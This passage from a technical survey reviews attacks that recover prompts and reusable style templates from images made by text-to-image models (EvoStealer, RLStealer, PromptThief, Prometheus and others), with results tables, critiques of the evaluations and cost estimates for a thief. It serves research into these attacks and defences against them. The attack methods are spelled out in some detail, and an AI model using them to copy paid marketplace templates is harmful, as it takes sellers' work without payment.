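Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a genetic algorithm, as PromptPirate does, but combine full descriptions instead of lists of modifiers. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, first writes ten descriptions of the target, each about 50 words long. The method then repeats the following steps for five generations:

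1. As in PromptPirate, it picks two high-scoring prompts from random draws as parents.
2. The vision-language model combines the parents while looking at the target. If one describes two dogs and the other three, it checks the picture to see which is right.
3. In one case out of ten, the model also corrects one to three details in the new prompt.
4. An image model makes three pictures from each new prompt, and their average similarity to the target becomes the prompt's score.
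5. The ten best prompts, old or new, go into the next generation.

This takes about six minutes and up to 180 generated pictures per target. The method uses those pictures only for scoring and doesn't show them to the vision-language model. When Buchnick and colleagues gave the model the pictures from both parents, the average CLIP similarity was 0.827, compared with 0.829 without them. ARPO and the GPT-4V pipeline center on comparing a replica with the target, but here a strong model worked just as well with only the descriptions and the target.

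The most informative comparison is with a much simpler method, in which the same model writes 60 descriptions at once and the attacker keeps the one that produces the best pictures. This method roughly matched or beat PEZ, CLIP Interrogator and other older methods. On Lexica images, it scored 0.78 on DreamSim, a measure designed to reflect human judgement, while CLIP Interrogator scored 0.72. CLIP Interrogator scored slightly higher on CLIP similarity, with 0.79 to 0.77.

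When PromptEvolver used a CLIP score to guide its search, it beat the simple method on 455 of 500 targets by CLIP similarity. When DreamSim replaced CLIP for both the search and the comparison, it won on 333. People preferred PromptEvolver's replica in 521 of 956 comparisons, or 54.5 percent. That advantage is statistically significant but much smaller than the one measured with CLIP. Most of the quality seems to come from having a capable model describe the picture and then choosing the best of many attempts.

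### Checking each detail against the picture

A description can also contain details that aren't in the picture. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tries to remove these without generating test images. A vision-language model lists the visible objects, and a detector finds where each one is. The vision-language model then describes each object from a close-up, and a set of rules splits the description into short claims.

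PROVE tests each claim much as Prometheus ranks phrases, by measuring how adding the claim to the object's name changes the CLIP score. But it uses only the relevant part of the picture. Suppose PROVE allows a drop of 0.02, and "dog" scores 0.27, "dog with a blue collar" 0.26 and "dog with a hat" 0.22 (invented numbers). PROVE keeps the collar and rejects the hat. It allows a small drop because CLIP often gives longer, more specific phrases a lower score even when they are true. CLIP is also poor at counting and judging positions, so PROVE uses the detector's boxes for these.

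The method did best on photographs of everyday scenes. On COCO photographs with the image model FLUX.1, its replicas scored 0.660 on DINO, which compares visual features, while replicas made from a vision-language model's plain description scored 0.578. Correct counts and positions probably help because these scenes often contain several objects.

On Lexica's AI-generated art, PROVE did not win outright in any of the six comparisons, which covered three measures and two image models. This contradicts the paper's claim that PROVE consistently beats the other methods. With FLUX.1, PromptMiner, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning, matched PROVE on LPIPS and beat it on the other two measures. Mallick and colleagues suspect that PromptMiner benefits from using the same generator for its search as for the target, and report that PROVE did better when the generators differed.

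### How much of a picture is in the noise

All of these methods leave the starting noise to chance, but Liu and colleagues argue that close reconstruction needs the right noise as well as a good prompt. They tested Dualin, which recovers both, with each part removed in turn. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images from DiffusionDB. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas at the same position in two pictures, and a higher score is better.

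| What the replica used | CLIP image similarity | LPIPS distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

The recovered noise raised Dualin's CLIP similarity from 0.807 to 0.928. With a prompt alone, Dualin did no better than the earlier method VGD, which scored 0.806 on the same data. Dualin's lead over VGD in CLIP similarity therefore comes from the noise, even though its prompts had higher CLIP scores for how well they matched the targets.

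Using the noise without a prompt gave a CLIP similarity of 0.739 and beat the full method on both LPIPS and SSIM. Liu and colleagues describe this result as a catastrophic drop, but their text gives the CLIP similarity as 0.263, which is the LPIPS distance, where lower is better. The noise preserves the layout well, but without a prompt the main subject can come out distorted.

Dualin needs access to the image model's internal workings, so it can't make the replica with a closed service such as Midjourney. It produces both a prompt and a block of noise, and using the prompt without the noise gives a picture much less like the original.

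### Whether anyone checked the original prompt

Several of these papers mostly score the generated images rather than the prompts, even when the original prompts are available for some of the targets. They call their task "prompt inversion", although that name suggests recovering the original prompt.

| Method | Targets with a known prompt | Comparison with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All except the Getty photographs | None |
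| ARPO | 50 images from DiffusionDB | None in the main results |
| PromptEvolver | 100 images from Lexica | None in the main results |
| PROVE | 100 images from Lexica | Text similarity, in the supplement |
| Dualin | Images from DiffusionDB | None |

Naseh and colleagues instruct GPT-4V to "deduce the original prompt", but they never measure how closely its answer matches that prompt. ARPO's "prompt fidelity" score compares the recovered prompt with the target image, not with the original prompt.

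PROVE is the exception. Its prompts had a text similarity to the originals of 0.470 for pictures made with FLUX.1 and 0.493 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.466 and 0.474 for a plain description by a vision-language model. Checking every detail made the prompts describe the picture more accurately but brought them hardly any closer to what the user wrote. PROVE also deliberately leaves out the names of artists and art websites, so it can't recover some of the most common modifiers in Lexica prompts.

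### How well people and models replicate images

*AtelierEval* (2026) compares people with models on 120 replication tasks. The people were 24 novices and 24 skilled users of image generators. Each person or model sees a target image and writes one prompt, without revising it. An image generator makes four pictures from the prompt, and an automated judge checks the best one against a list of up to 20 details, such as the objects, their positions and the style.

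The table gives the percentage of details that were correct in two generators' pictures and the percentage that the prompts mentioned. The three models were told to analyse the target in a structured way before writing.

| Who wrote the prompt | Pictures, GPT-Image-1 | Pictures, Flux.1 Pro | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 57.3 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.3 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
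| Skilled people | 70.4 | 53.3 | 71.3 |
| Novices | 43.8 | 40.9 | 40.4 |

A novice with one of these models can therefore replicate a picture slightly better than a skilled person working alone. Even with simpler instructions, the models scored between 65.6 and 71.6 on GPT-Image-1. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark's developers suggest that the models win because they describe visual details more precisely than people do. But skilled people mentioned more of the required details than any of the three models (last column), which doesn't fit this explanation well. The models may instead have phrased the details in ways that the generators followed more reliably. The choice of generator mattered more than precision or phrasing, as the same skilled people scored 17 points higher on GPT-Image-1 than on Flux.1 Pro.

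Revision would probably improve these scores, but not always. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), one model described a target image and then corrected an image generator's attempts for up to ten rounds. The generator received its own previous picture and all the instructions so far, but never the target. The 140 targets included simple shapes, charts, diagrams and 20 photographs. The replica's quality depended mostly on the describing model, while the generator determined whether further rounds improved the picture or made it worse. Function graphs and geometric diagrams were the hardest to reproduce.

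An attacker who automates this loop may not notice when it starts making the picture worse. Two of the judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed only 62 percent of the time on whether the first or last attempt was closer to the target. Even the best automated judge showed only slight to fair agreement with people. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports a related problem with standard similarity scores when people repeatedly rewrite prompts to match a target. Adjusting LPIPS, one such score, to people's own rankings improved the agreement, so an attacker could reduce the problem by collecting some human judgements first.

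### Giving the generator the picture itself

A user needs to describe a picture in words only if the generator doesn't accept images. Many image models now take a reference picture along with text, so the user can upload the target and write a short instruction about what to keep or change. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes an agent system whose instructions recommend this combination over text alone for better fidelity. That recommendation is a design choice for producing accurate images in general, not a measurement of how closely a generator can copy a given target.

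*AtelierEval* and the Image Reconstruction Game both withhold the target image from the generator, so their scores reflect how much of an image words can convey. Those scores probably understate how close a replica someone could make by uploading the target image. When someone can upload it, hiding the prompt does little to protect the image, although it can still protect the prompt's wording.

Reference images also complicate prompt recovery. Midjourney users could include an image's web address in their prompts, and Naseh and colleagues left those examples out of their training set. Because the text of such a prompt explains only part of the result, someone who recovered every word might still be unable to reproduce the picture without the image the user supplied.

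## Stealing a template that works for new subjects

A prompt buyer who wants new pictures in the same style has little use for a close copy of the seller's sample picture. Wu and colleagues note that sellers test a template on a range of subjects before listing it. A stolen template is worth as much as the original only if it passes the same test.

One marketplace template has a blank for the subject and specifies a logo in a "funny children's hand drawn style" with pastel colors, a black background and the handwritten word "hello". The table compares a shortened version of this template with an invented prompt that someone might write to replicate the bear logo.

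| Prompt | With "bear" | With "alligator" |
|---|---|---|
| [subject], children's hand-drawn logo, pastel colors, black background | A bear logo | An alligator logo in the same style |
| a smiling [subject] with furry ears and a honey pot, crayon logo on black | A closer copy of the seller's bear | An alligator with furry ears and a honey pot |

The ears and the honey pot, like the golden sun in Wu and colleagues' sample picture, are details of one picture and not part of the style. A thief with only the bear picture can't easily tell which details to leave out, but could rule out the honey pot by comparing that picture with one of an alligator made from the same template.

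### The Prism benchmark

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called Prism to measure template stealing and published it in Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2025. They collected 100 free templates from PromptBase and a similar site, LaPrompt, and used DALL-E 3 to make nine pictures from each. After removing unsuitable templates and near-duplicates, they had 50 templates and 450 pictures. The attacker sees five of each template's nine pictures, which leaves four for testing new subjects.

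Half of the templates are classed as easy and half as hard. The hard ones have unusual modifiers, abstract subjects or very detailed pictures. Their modifiers are shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 65 for the easy ones.

The benchmark is probably easier than a real marketplace. Wu and colleagues removed templates that were difficult to reproduce, such as those naming a particular artist's style, although they found that many templates on sale name artists or historical styles. They also regenerated pictures that didn't match the rest of their set, which is more realistic because sellers choose their best samples too.

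### How EvoStealer separates style from subject

The attack that Wu and colleagues tested on Prism is called EvoStealer. A multimodal model, such as GPT-4o, first describes each of the five pictures in three parts:

- The subject is what the picture shows.
- The modifiers describe its artistic style, composition, mood and medium. Limiting them to these four categories makes the model less likely to mistake part of a subject for style, such as "peaceful" in "peaceful scene".
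- The supplements are any other details, such as "radiating lines suggesting motion".

EvoStealer then combines the descriptions by differential evolution, an algorithm that people normally use on lists of numbers. The algorithm picks three lists at random and computes

β = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

where F controls the size of the change. For example, if x₁ = (2, 5), x₂ = (4, 1), x₃ = (3, 3) and F = 0.5, then β = (2.5, 4). The algorithm mixes β with an existing list to produce a new candidate.

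Subtraction doesn't work on descriptions, so EvoStealer has the model do something similar with words:

1. The model compares two descriptions. It picks out the modifiers that differ and the supplements that both have in common.
2. It revises these while looking at a random sample picture. It might drop "cartoon style" if the picture is surrealist, or add a detail that the descriptions missed.
3. It adds the result to a third description.
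4. It combines this with an existing description. The new description keeps everything the two have in common, and the model mixes only the parts that differ.
5. The attacker scores the new templates and keeps the best for the next round. There are five rounds, with five candidates in each.

The first step treats supplements differently because they tend to be long and specific to one picture. If the bear's supplements are "wobbly outlines" and "honey pot in the corner", and the alligator's are "wobbly outlines" and "water lilies", the step keeps only "wobbly outlines", which both share.

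The score also favors features the samples share. Half of it measures how well the template, filled in with each sample's subject, matches the five pictures on average. Mentioning a honey pot in the template would improve the match with one picture but probably worsen it with the other four. The other half compares one generated picture with the matching sample. Both halves use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

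### EvoStealer's results

The table gives the average of five similarity scores, out of 100. One score is for the pictures' subjects, two are for their general look, and two are for the text of the prompts. EvoStealer used GPT-4o for these results. Two of the averages in the paper don't match the individual scores, so the table uses recalculated values (71.1 instead of 70.9 for CLIP Interrogator, and 78.5 instead of 79.1 for EvoStealer).

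| Method | Easy, sample subjects | Easy, new subjects | Hard, sample subjects | Hard, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 60.7 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 71.1 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| EvoStealer | 79.5 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 74.2 |

EvoStealer's score fell by only about one point when the subject changed. PromptStealer's fell by about the same on easy templates but by 3.6 points on hard ones, where CLIP Interrogator's fell by 5.0. In a human evaluation with only three raters, people also preferred EvoStealer's style on new subjects, rating it 4.60 out of 5 for easy templates and 4.48 for hard ones, compared with 3.80 and 3.74 for CLIP Interrogator.

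The comparison doesn't show how much of this lead comes from the evolutionary search. For the new subjects, Wu and colleagues tested the older methods using a prompt from one randomly chosen sample, while EvoStealer combined information from five. A fairer baseline would have been to ask GPT-4o to summarise the style of all five pictures.

EvoStealer costs about $1.70 per template, including $0.36 for nine final pictures that the attacker doesn't need to get the template. Wu and colleagues put the price of a template at $3 to $9 and acknowledge that the saving isn't large. The attack would be cheaper if the scoring left out the generated pictures, and removing them lowered the average similarity only from 77.0 to 75.7. Removing the supplements lowered it to 74.2.

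EvoStealer failed on the "hello" logo because it has no specific step for reading text in a picture. It also had trouble with the styles of particular artists and periods, and with fine details in complex, colorful pictures.

### RLStealer learns which edit to make

RLStealer, which Zou presented in October 2025, uses similar edits but trains a small neural network, the agent, to choose among them. GPT-4o first describes several sample pictures and summarises their common style, which gives the attack a starting template. The process then has the usual parts of reinforcement learning:

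- **State:** the current template, which a language model converts into a list of 768 numbers.
- **Actions:** four ways to combine two descriptions. The first keeps only what they have in common. The second keeps the common modifiers but picks supplements at random. The third changes the parts that differ, guided by the sample pictures. The fourth mixes both descriptions with details from one sample picture.
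- **Reward:** a score for the template that results from the action.

The agent makes eight edits in each training run. An algorithm called PPO then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely, while limiting how much the agent can change in one update. The reward is

r = 0.4r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 0.2r₃

where r₁ is how well the filled-in template matches the sample pictures, r₂ is the similarity between a newly generated picture and its sample, and r₃ is the similarity between the recovered template and the real one. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.24 + 0.32 + 0.14 = 0.70. The attacker can calculate r₃ during training because they use free templates whose text they already have.

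Zou compared RLStealer with EvoStealer and with a random strategy, which makes eight random edits and keeps the template with the highest r₁. These are the same average scores as before:

| Method | Easy, sample subjects | Easy, new subjects | Hard, sample subjects | Hard, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoStealer | 79.5 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Random strategy | 78.4 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
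| RLStealer | 80.1 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 75.2 |

RLStealer scores highest, but on new subjects from hard templates it beats random edits by only about 0.1 points. Random edits also beat EvoStealer on these subjects. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from GPT-4o's descriptions and edits, and little from learning which edit to choose. Zou didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds because of the cost, so small differences could be due to chance.

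The results may also be too favorable to RLStealer. Zou trained the agent on 20 of Prism's 50 templates and doesn't say whether the test excluded them. If the test included them, the agent had already received rewards for getting close to the text of some test templates. RLStealer's clearest gains were in one of the two text scores, which rose from 74.2 to 79.8 for new subjects on easy templates, while the picture scores were mixed.

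Training RLStealer's agent requires 160 generated pictures, which cost $6.40. The agent can then steal templates without generating any more. Zou divides the $6.40 by all 50 templates to get $0.128 each, compared with $1.00 for the 25 pictures that EvoStealer needs per template. But the attacker already had the text of the 20 training templates, so the cost is about $0.21 for each of the other 30. RLStealer's pictures cost less than EvoStealer's only if the attacker steals at least seven new templates. These figures exclude the cost of GPT-4o.

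### Swapping the subject of a stolen prompt

PromptThief and Prometheus recover a prompt from a single picture, but an attacker can still replace the subject in that prompt. Deng and colleagues tested this by changing the subject to a young wife, a young husband or an elderly man. They measured style similarity before and after the swap. The last column gives the share of the original score that remained.

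| Method | Original subject | After a swap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptThief | 0.63 | 0.51–0.53 | 81–84% |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.50 | 0.41–0.43 | 82–86% |
| GPT-4o description | 0.44 | 0.38–0.40 | 86–91% |
| DI+FT | 0.40 | 0.29–0.32 | 73–80% |
| PromptStealer | 0.46 | 0.22–0.27 | 48–59% |
| BLIP caption | 0.22 | 0.02–0.03 | 9–14% |

PromptThief had the highest style similarity after every swap, so it would be the most useful of these methods to a thief. But it kept no larger a share of its style similarity than CLIP Interrogator or GPT-4o did, which doesn't support Deng and colleagues' claim that it is much more robust to changes of subject. PromptThief also had an advantage in this test because it uses the same style measure to choose its modifiers.

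Recovering a prompt's text doesn't guarantee a reusable template. PromptStealer tied with PromptThief on text similarity in the main Lexica test, but its style similarity after the subject was swapped was only about half as high. Its common modifiers, such as "sharp focus", may do little to keep the style the same when the subject changes.

The test doesn't score the original prompt after the same swap. Even the real prompt might produce a noticeably different style if its subject changed from a building to an elderly man, so the theft may not account for all of the drop. Prism avoids this problem by comparing a stolen template's pictures with the real template's pictures of the same new subject. Deng and colleagues' three new subjects were all people, so the results may not apply to a template for landscapes or logos.

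*Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a similar test of Prometheus on its 24 marketplace prompts, which cover eight styles with three subjects each. After GPT-4o replaced the subject in each recovered prompt, Prometheus scored 0.832 on image similarity, compared with 0.785 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.775 for PromptStealer. Prometheus had scored at least 0.901 with the original subjects.

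Its text similarity, by contrast, rose from at best 0.814 before the swap to 0.835 after it, probably because the attacker supplies the new subject. That part of the prompt is then correct even if Prometheus described the original subject badly. The researchers count a stolen prompt as successful if its text similarity is above 0.8, and the success rate also rose, to 70.8 percent. This doesn't mean that 70.8 percent of the stolen prompts kept their style.

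Replacing the subject can also require changing more than one word. Prometheus's prompt for the picture of the two talking Mickey Mice included "Mickey Mouse statue" among the modifiers, and CLIP Interrogator's prompt for the same picture mentioned a Disney style twice. Someone who wants SpongeBob instead has to find and change such phrases, whereas the buyer of a real template only has to fill in the subject.

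### Do more sample pictures help a thief?

More pictures should help a thief distinguish the style from details that appear by chance. If a detail that isn't in the template has a 30 percent chance of appearing in any one picture, the chance that it appears in every picture is 9 percent with two pictures, 2.7 percent with three and 0.8 percent with four. In this simple model, most of the benefit comes from the second and third pictures.

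The Prometheus researchers tested this by recovering a prompt from each of the three pictures in a style and having GPT-4o merge the three prompts. The table compares the merged prompts with prompts recovered from single pictures, with the subject replaced in both.

| Method | Image similarity, one picture | Image similarity, merged | Success rate, one picture | Success rate, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
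| Prometheus | 0.832 | 0.834 | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| PromptStealer | 0.775 | 0.796 | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o description | 0.767 | 0.803 | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.785 | 0.808 | 22.9% | 72.9% |

Merging hardly changed Prometheus's pictures but improved those of the weaker methods. CLIP Interrogator's success rate more than tripled, but this exaggerates the improvement, because its average text similarity rose only from 0.779 to 0.805, which was enough to move many prompts past the 0.8 threshold. A seller who shows several pictures therefore mostly helps thieves who use simple tools.

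Wu and colleagues recommend showing only two to four pictures and call this an effective defence, but they didn't test how the number of pictures affects the attack. EvoStealer used five pictures, so a limit of four would remove only one, and the merged prompts in the Prometheus test needed only three. Cutting a listing from nine pictures to four probably does little to stop a thief. Showing one picture would hide more, but Prometheus still does fairly well with one, and buyers would have no evidence that the template works for other subjects.

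The choice of pictures may matter as much as the number. A thief can identify the common style more easily from one picture each of a cat, a train and a castle than from nine pictures of cats. If every picture shows a cat, the thief can't tell whether the soft outlines come from the template or from the fur. Customers can't tell either, so a seller who shows only cats may lose buyers who want trains.

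## Checking whether a prompt has really been recovered

Researchers usually report an attack's success as a similarity score. A score of 0.80 means little unless the reader knows what a useless prompt and a perfect one would score. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues argued that earlier attacks on image prompts were less effective than their published scores suggested. Their paper suggests a sensible order for checking how well an attack works: setting a floor and a ceiling for each score, comparing the attack with a general-purpose tool, finding out which phrases matter, and calculating what the attack costs.

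### Setting a floor and a ceiling

The floor is the score an attacker would get with no information about the prompt. Deng and colleagues estimated it for images by measuring the average CLIP similarity between a target image and 100 unrelated samples. The ceiling is the score of a perfect answer, which they found by running the original prompt again and comparing the new image with the target.

The ceiling is usually below 1 because the same prompt gives a different picture with a new seed. Mächtle and colleagues changed only the seed and measured a median CLIP distance of 0.19, which puts the typical ceiling at about 0.81. An attack that scored 0.78 in that setting would be close to the best possible result. This ceiling can't be reused for other experiments. PromptThief averaged 0.89 in its own tests, above 0.81, probably because the image models and settings were different.

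A tester who has the original prompt can remove most of this uncertainty by generating images from both prompts with the same new seed. A perfectly recovered prompt then produces an identical picture, so its similarity score is exactly 1. Mächtle and colleagues compared attacks this way with five different seeds and averaged the results. The method works only if the tester can set the image model's seed.

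For some measures, the best achievable score is much less obvious. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of pictures differ, and 0 means no difference. When Williams and colleagues ran the original prompts again, the FID was still 209.8, probably because each set had at most 20 pictures. Prompts from PRISM (unrelated to the Prism benchmark), a method in which GPT-4o mini repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the results, scored 262.0, and PEZ's prompts scored 280.4.

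PRISM's distance is 7 percent lower than PEZ's if the best possible score is 0, and 26 percent lower if it is 209.8. BLIP-2's captions came between the two at 270.1. Their lead over PEZ depends on the measure, though, because they roughly tied with PEZ on KID, a similar measure on which the original prompts scored almost exactly 0.

### Prompt significance

Deng and colleagues build the floor and ceiling into a measure called prompt significance, or PS:

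PS = STS × (SIIS − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

STS is the text similarity between the recovered and original prompts, and SIIS is the image similarity between their pictures. Both are cosine similarities of CLIP embeddings. The fraction measures how far the image score is from the floor towards the ceiling. This spreads out the image scores, which are otherwise so close together that good and poor attacks look alike.

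Suppose (with invented numbers) that the text similarity is 0.60 and the image similarity is 0.75. Unrelated pictures score 0.50, and the original prompt scores 0.90 when someone runs it again. Then

PS = 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60 × 0.625 = 0.375

The raw image score of 0.75 is only 62.5 percent of the way from the floor to the ceiling, though it looks fairly high.

Because PS multiplies the two parts, a paraphrase gets a lower score even if it reproduces the picture perfectly. A prompt with a text similarity of 0.40 that reproduces the picture as well as the original does gets a PS of 0.40 × 1 = 0.40. The low score makes sense for prompt recovery, but the same prompt is a complete success at image replication.

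PS also doesn't show which part is weak. A prompt with a text similarity of 0.80 whose picture is halfway between the floor and the ceiling gets 0.40 too. It would be more useful to an investigator, but less useful to someone who wants the picture. A fair report of PS needs to include both parts.

### Measuring style separately

For style, Deng and colleagues use Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD). In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built CSD by training CLIP further on 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags, such as the names of artists, media and art movements. This training moves the embeddings of images that share a tag closer together and those of images that don't further apart.

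The model also learns to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. Developers of object-recognition models often change the colors or add blur to such copies, which teaches a model to ignore style. CSD's developers only flipped, rotated and resized them, because these changes leave the style intact.

In one test, CSD searched about 64,000 artworks for the one closest in style to a given artwork. The closest match was by the same artist 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for CLIP and 0.09 percent by chance. CSD is therefore better than CLIP at comparing styles, but CLIP's image embeddings also contain a lot of information about style.

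Somepalli and colleagues examined generated pictures in the styles of 96 artists and suggested that a similarity score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent, while a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These thresholds are for comparing one picture with the average of an artist's works, so they are only a rough guide when comparing two individual pictures, as Deng and colleagues do.

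### Why a match between prompt and picture proves little

Researchers also use CLIP to score how well a recovered prompt matches a picture. Deng and colleagues call this score SITS, for semantic image-text similarity. On Lexica images, its correlation with both text similarity and image similarity was close to zero or negative, which they attribute to CLIP's weakness on style.

Their formula suggests a simpler reason. It compares the recovered prompt with the picture generated from that same prompt, so neither the original prompt nor the target image affects the score. If the target shows a treehouse and the attacker recovers "a bowl of soup", the image model will draw a bowl of soup and the prompt will still score highly.

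Comparing the recovered prompt with the target image instead avoids this flaw, but the score is still unreliable. Every optimiser that Williams and colleagues tested, including the worst, produced prompts that scored higher on this measure than the original prompts.

CLIP similarity also favors attacks that search for a high CLIP score, a problem Mallick and colleagues call evaluation circularity. In their test on Lexica prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5, CLIP Interrogator, which chooses phrases to raise this score, scored highest at 0.841. On DINO, which compares the pictures themselves, it scored only 0.587, while a vision-language model's plain description scored 0.627.

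### Comparing the attack with a general tool

A dedicated attack should do better than a general model that just describes the picture. A paper's largest lead over other methods doesn't show this. For example, *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that Prometheus beat other methods by up to 0.200 on prompt fidelity, but 0.200 is its lead over the weakest of them.

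Deng and colleagues compared general tools (BLIP, CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4o) with dedicated black-box attacks (PromptStealer and DI+FT) on 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from Lexica. The dedicated attacks did better on text similarity but had no significant advantage on image or style similarity. With 1,000 pairs, even a fairly small advantage should have been detectable.

The table gives their main results for Lexica images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including their own attack, PromptThief.

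| Method | Text similarity | Image similarity | Style similarity | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o description | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| PH2P | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| PEZ | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Textual inversion | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| DI+FT | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
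| PromptStealer | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| PromptThief | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

PromptStealer and DI+FT clearly beat the plain BLIP caption on every measure, so the lack of an advantage applies only to the comparison with CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4o. Mächtle and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. When the subject was unknown, PromptStealer beat CLIP Interrogator on text similarity but scored lower on CLIP image similarity (0.71 versus 0.75).

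Deng and colleagues conclude that most of the extra words that dedicated attacks recover have little effect on the picture. Another explanation is that PromptStealer often gets the subject wrong, which spoils the picture even if the modifiers are right. When Mächtle and colleagues gave both methods the correct subject, PromptStealer moved slightly ahead on image similarity, scoring 0.80 to 0.78. Human ratings collected by Shen and colleagues suggest that CLIP image similarity may also miss differences that people notice.

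Which method scores best can also depend on the image model. In Mallick and colleagues' tests on Lexica prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a vision-language model's plain description had a DINO score of 0.627, ahead of the dedicated attacks PROVE (0.611) and PromptMiner (0.596). With FLUX.1, the description scored 0.621, while both attacks scored about 0.74. Testing on only one image model can therefore make a dedicated attack look unnecessary or very effective.

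### How far ahead is PromptThief?

PromptThief scores highest or ties for highest in every column, but Deng and colleagues chose the measures and designed the attack around some of them. Its training rewards text similarity, which is also part of PS, and its search picks phrases by style similarity. PromptThief leads CLIP Interrogator by 0.12 on image similarity, the only column the attack doesn't directly optimise. That lead is better evidence for PromptThief than its PS score, though its training and test prompts may overlap, which would affect every column.

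PromptThief and PromptStealer both have a text similarity of 0.69, so the difference in their PS, 0.53 compared with 0.37, must come from the pictures. Deng and colleagues instead take PromptThief's higher PS as a sign that its prompts are much closer to the originals in wording and style. Dividing each method's PS by its text similarity roughly shows where its pictures fall between the floor and the ceiling. The result is 77 percent for PromptThief, 60 percent for CLIP Interrogator and 54 percent for PromptStealer.

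On ten marketplace prompts, PromptThief had a PS of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the next best was PromptStealer at 0.27. With DALL-E 3, PromptThief had 0.61, and the next best was CLIP Interrogator at 0.38. CLIP Interrogator is a free general tool, yet it can match the earlier dedicated attacks even on prompts that people sell.

### Removing one phrase at a time

An attack can recover most of a prompt and still miss the phrase that makes it worth buying. To find such phrases, Deng and colleagues remove each one in turn and measure the change. The contribution of a phrase X is

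C(X) = H(M) − H(M₋ₓ)

where M is the picture from the full prompt, M₋ₓ is the picture without X, and H is a quality score.

Suppose H is style similarity to the target and the full prompt scores 0.90 (these numbers are again invented). Removing "backlit" lowers the score to 0.88, a contribution of 0.02, while removing "syd mead" lowers it to 0.65, a contribution of 0.25. An attack that misses only "backlit" has therefore done much better than one that misses only "syd mead", although each has missed one modifier.

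The choice of the similarity measure H affects which phrases seem important. When Deng and colleagues removed phrases from Lexica prompts, text similarity fell sharply for only a few of them, while style similarity responded to a wider range of modifiers. Text similarity takes less compute because it doesn't require images, but it can miss phrases that matter to a buyer.

Removing a token takes away its own contribution and also raises the weights of the remaining tokens, because the cross-attention weights at each location add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the third raises the others to 0.625 and 0.375. Deng and colleagues derive an upper limit on a token's contribution that has one term for the token itself and another for the change in the remaining weights.

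A token's actual contribution can be far below the limit, so the limit doesn't identify the important phrases. The derivation also keeps the encodings of the other tokens fixed, but CLIP's text encoder processes tokens in context, so removing a phrase can change the encodings of later tokens. Generating the pictures is a more reliable test, and it works on closed models whose attention weights are hidden.

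Mächtle and colleagues found that a new seed usually changes the picture more than a new modifier does, so the test needs the same seed for every version of the prompt. Otherwise, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of a phrase.

Phrases with similar meanings can also hide each other's effect. If a prompt contains both "highly detailed" and "intricate", removing either one may barely change the picture, while removing both makes it much plainer. Testers should therefore remove similar phrases together as well as separately.

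### The 9.88 percent error

Deng and colleagues understate PromptStealer's success when they write that it recovered only 9.88 percent of modifiers. That figure, from Shen and colleagues, is the share of distinct modifiers that people used more than ten times. PromptStealer's modifier overlap on Lexica was 0.43. This score can't be higher than the share of original modifiers recovered, because wrong additions only lower it, so PromptStealer recovered at least 43 percent of a prompt's modifiers on average. If it returned about as many modifiers as the original prompts contained, the share was about 60 percent. On the ten marketplace prompts in the original study, the overlap was 0.22, so PromptStealer recovered at least 22 percent of the modifiers on average.

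### Working out the cost

A thief who only wants to avoid paying for a $3.99 prompt breaks even at 665 queries if each one costs $0.006. That price holds if a Midjourney subscriber makes 900 images each month in fast mode and 4,320 in a slower mode that takes up to ten minutes per image. At $0.04 per image, the price implied by Zou's costs for RLStealer, the thief breaks even at 99 queries. PromptThief needs at most about 67, so it would still cost less than the prompt.

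Failed attempts lower the limit further. If only half of the prompts an attacker recovers are usable, the attacker can afford about 332 queries per attempt at the Midjourney price. The attacker also needs a way to recognise the failures, or they'll rely on bad prompts.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the white-box methods fail this cost test. They calculate that PEZ costs $6.25 per prompt, and that PH2P and textual inversion each cost more than $12. But these totals seem to include a Midjourney charge for every search step. PEZ doesn't generate any images during its search, and the other two run on the attacker's own copy of an open model.

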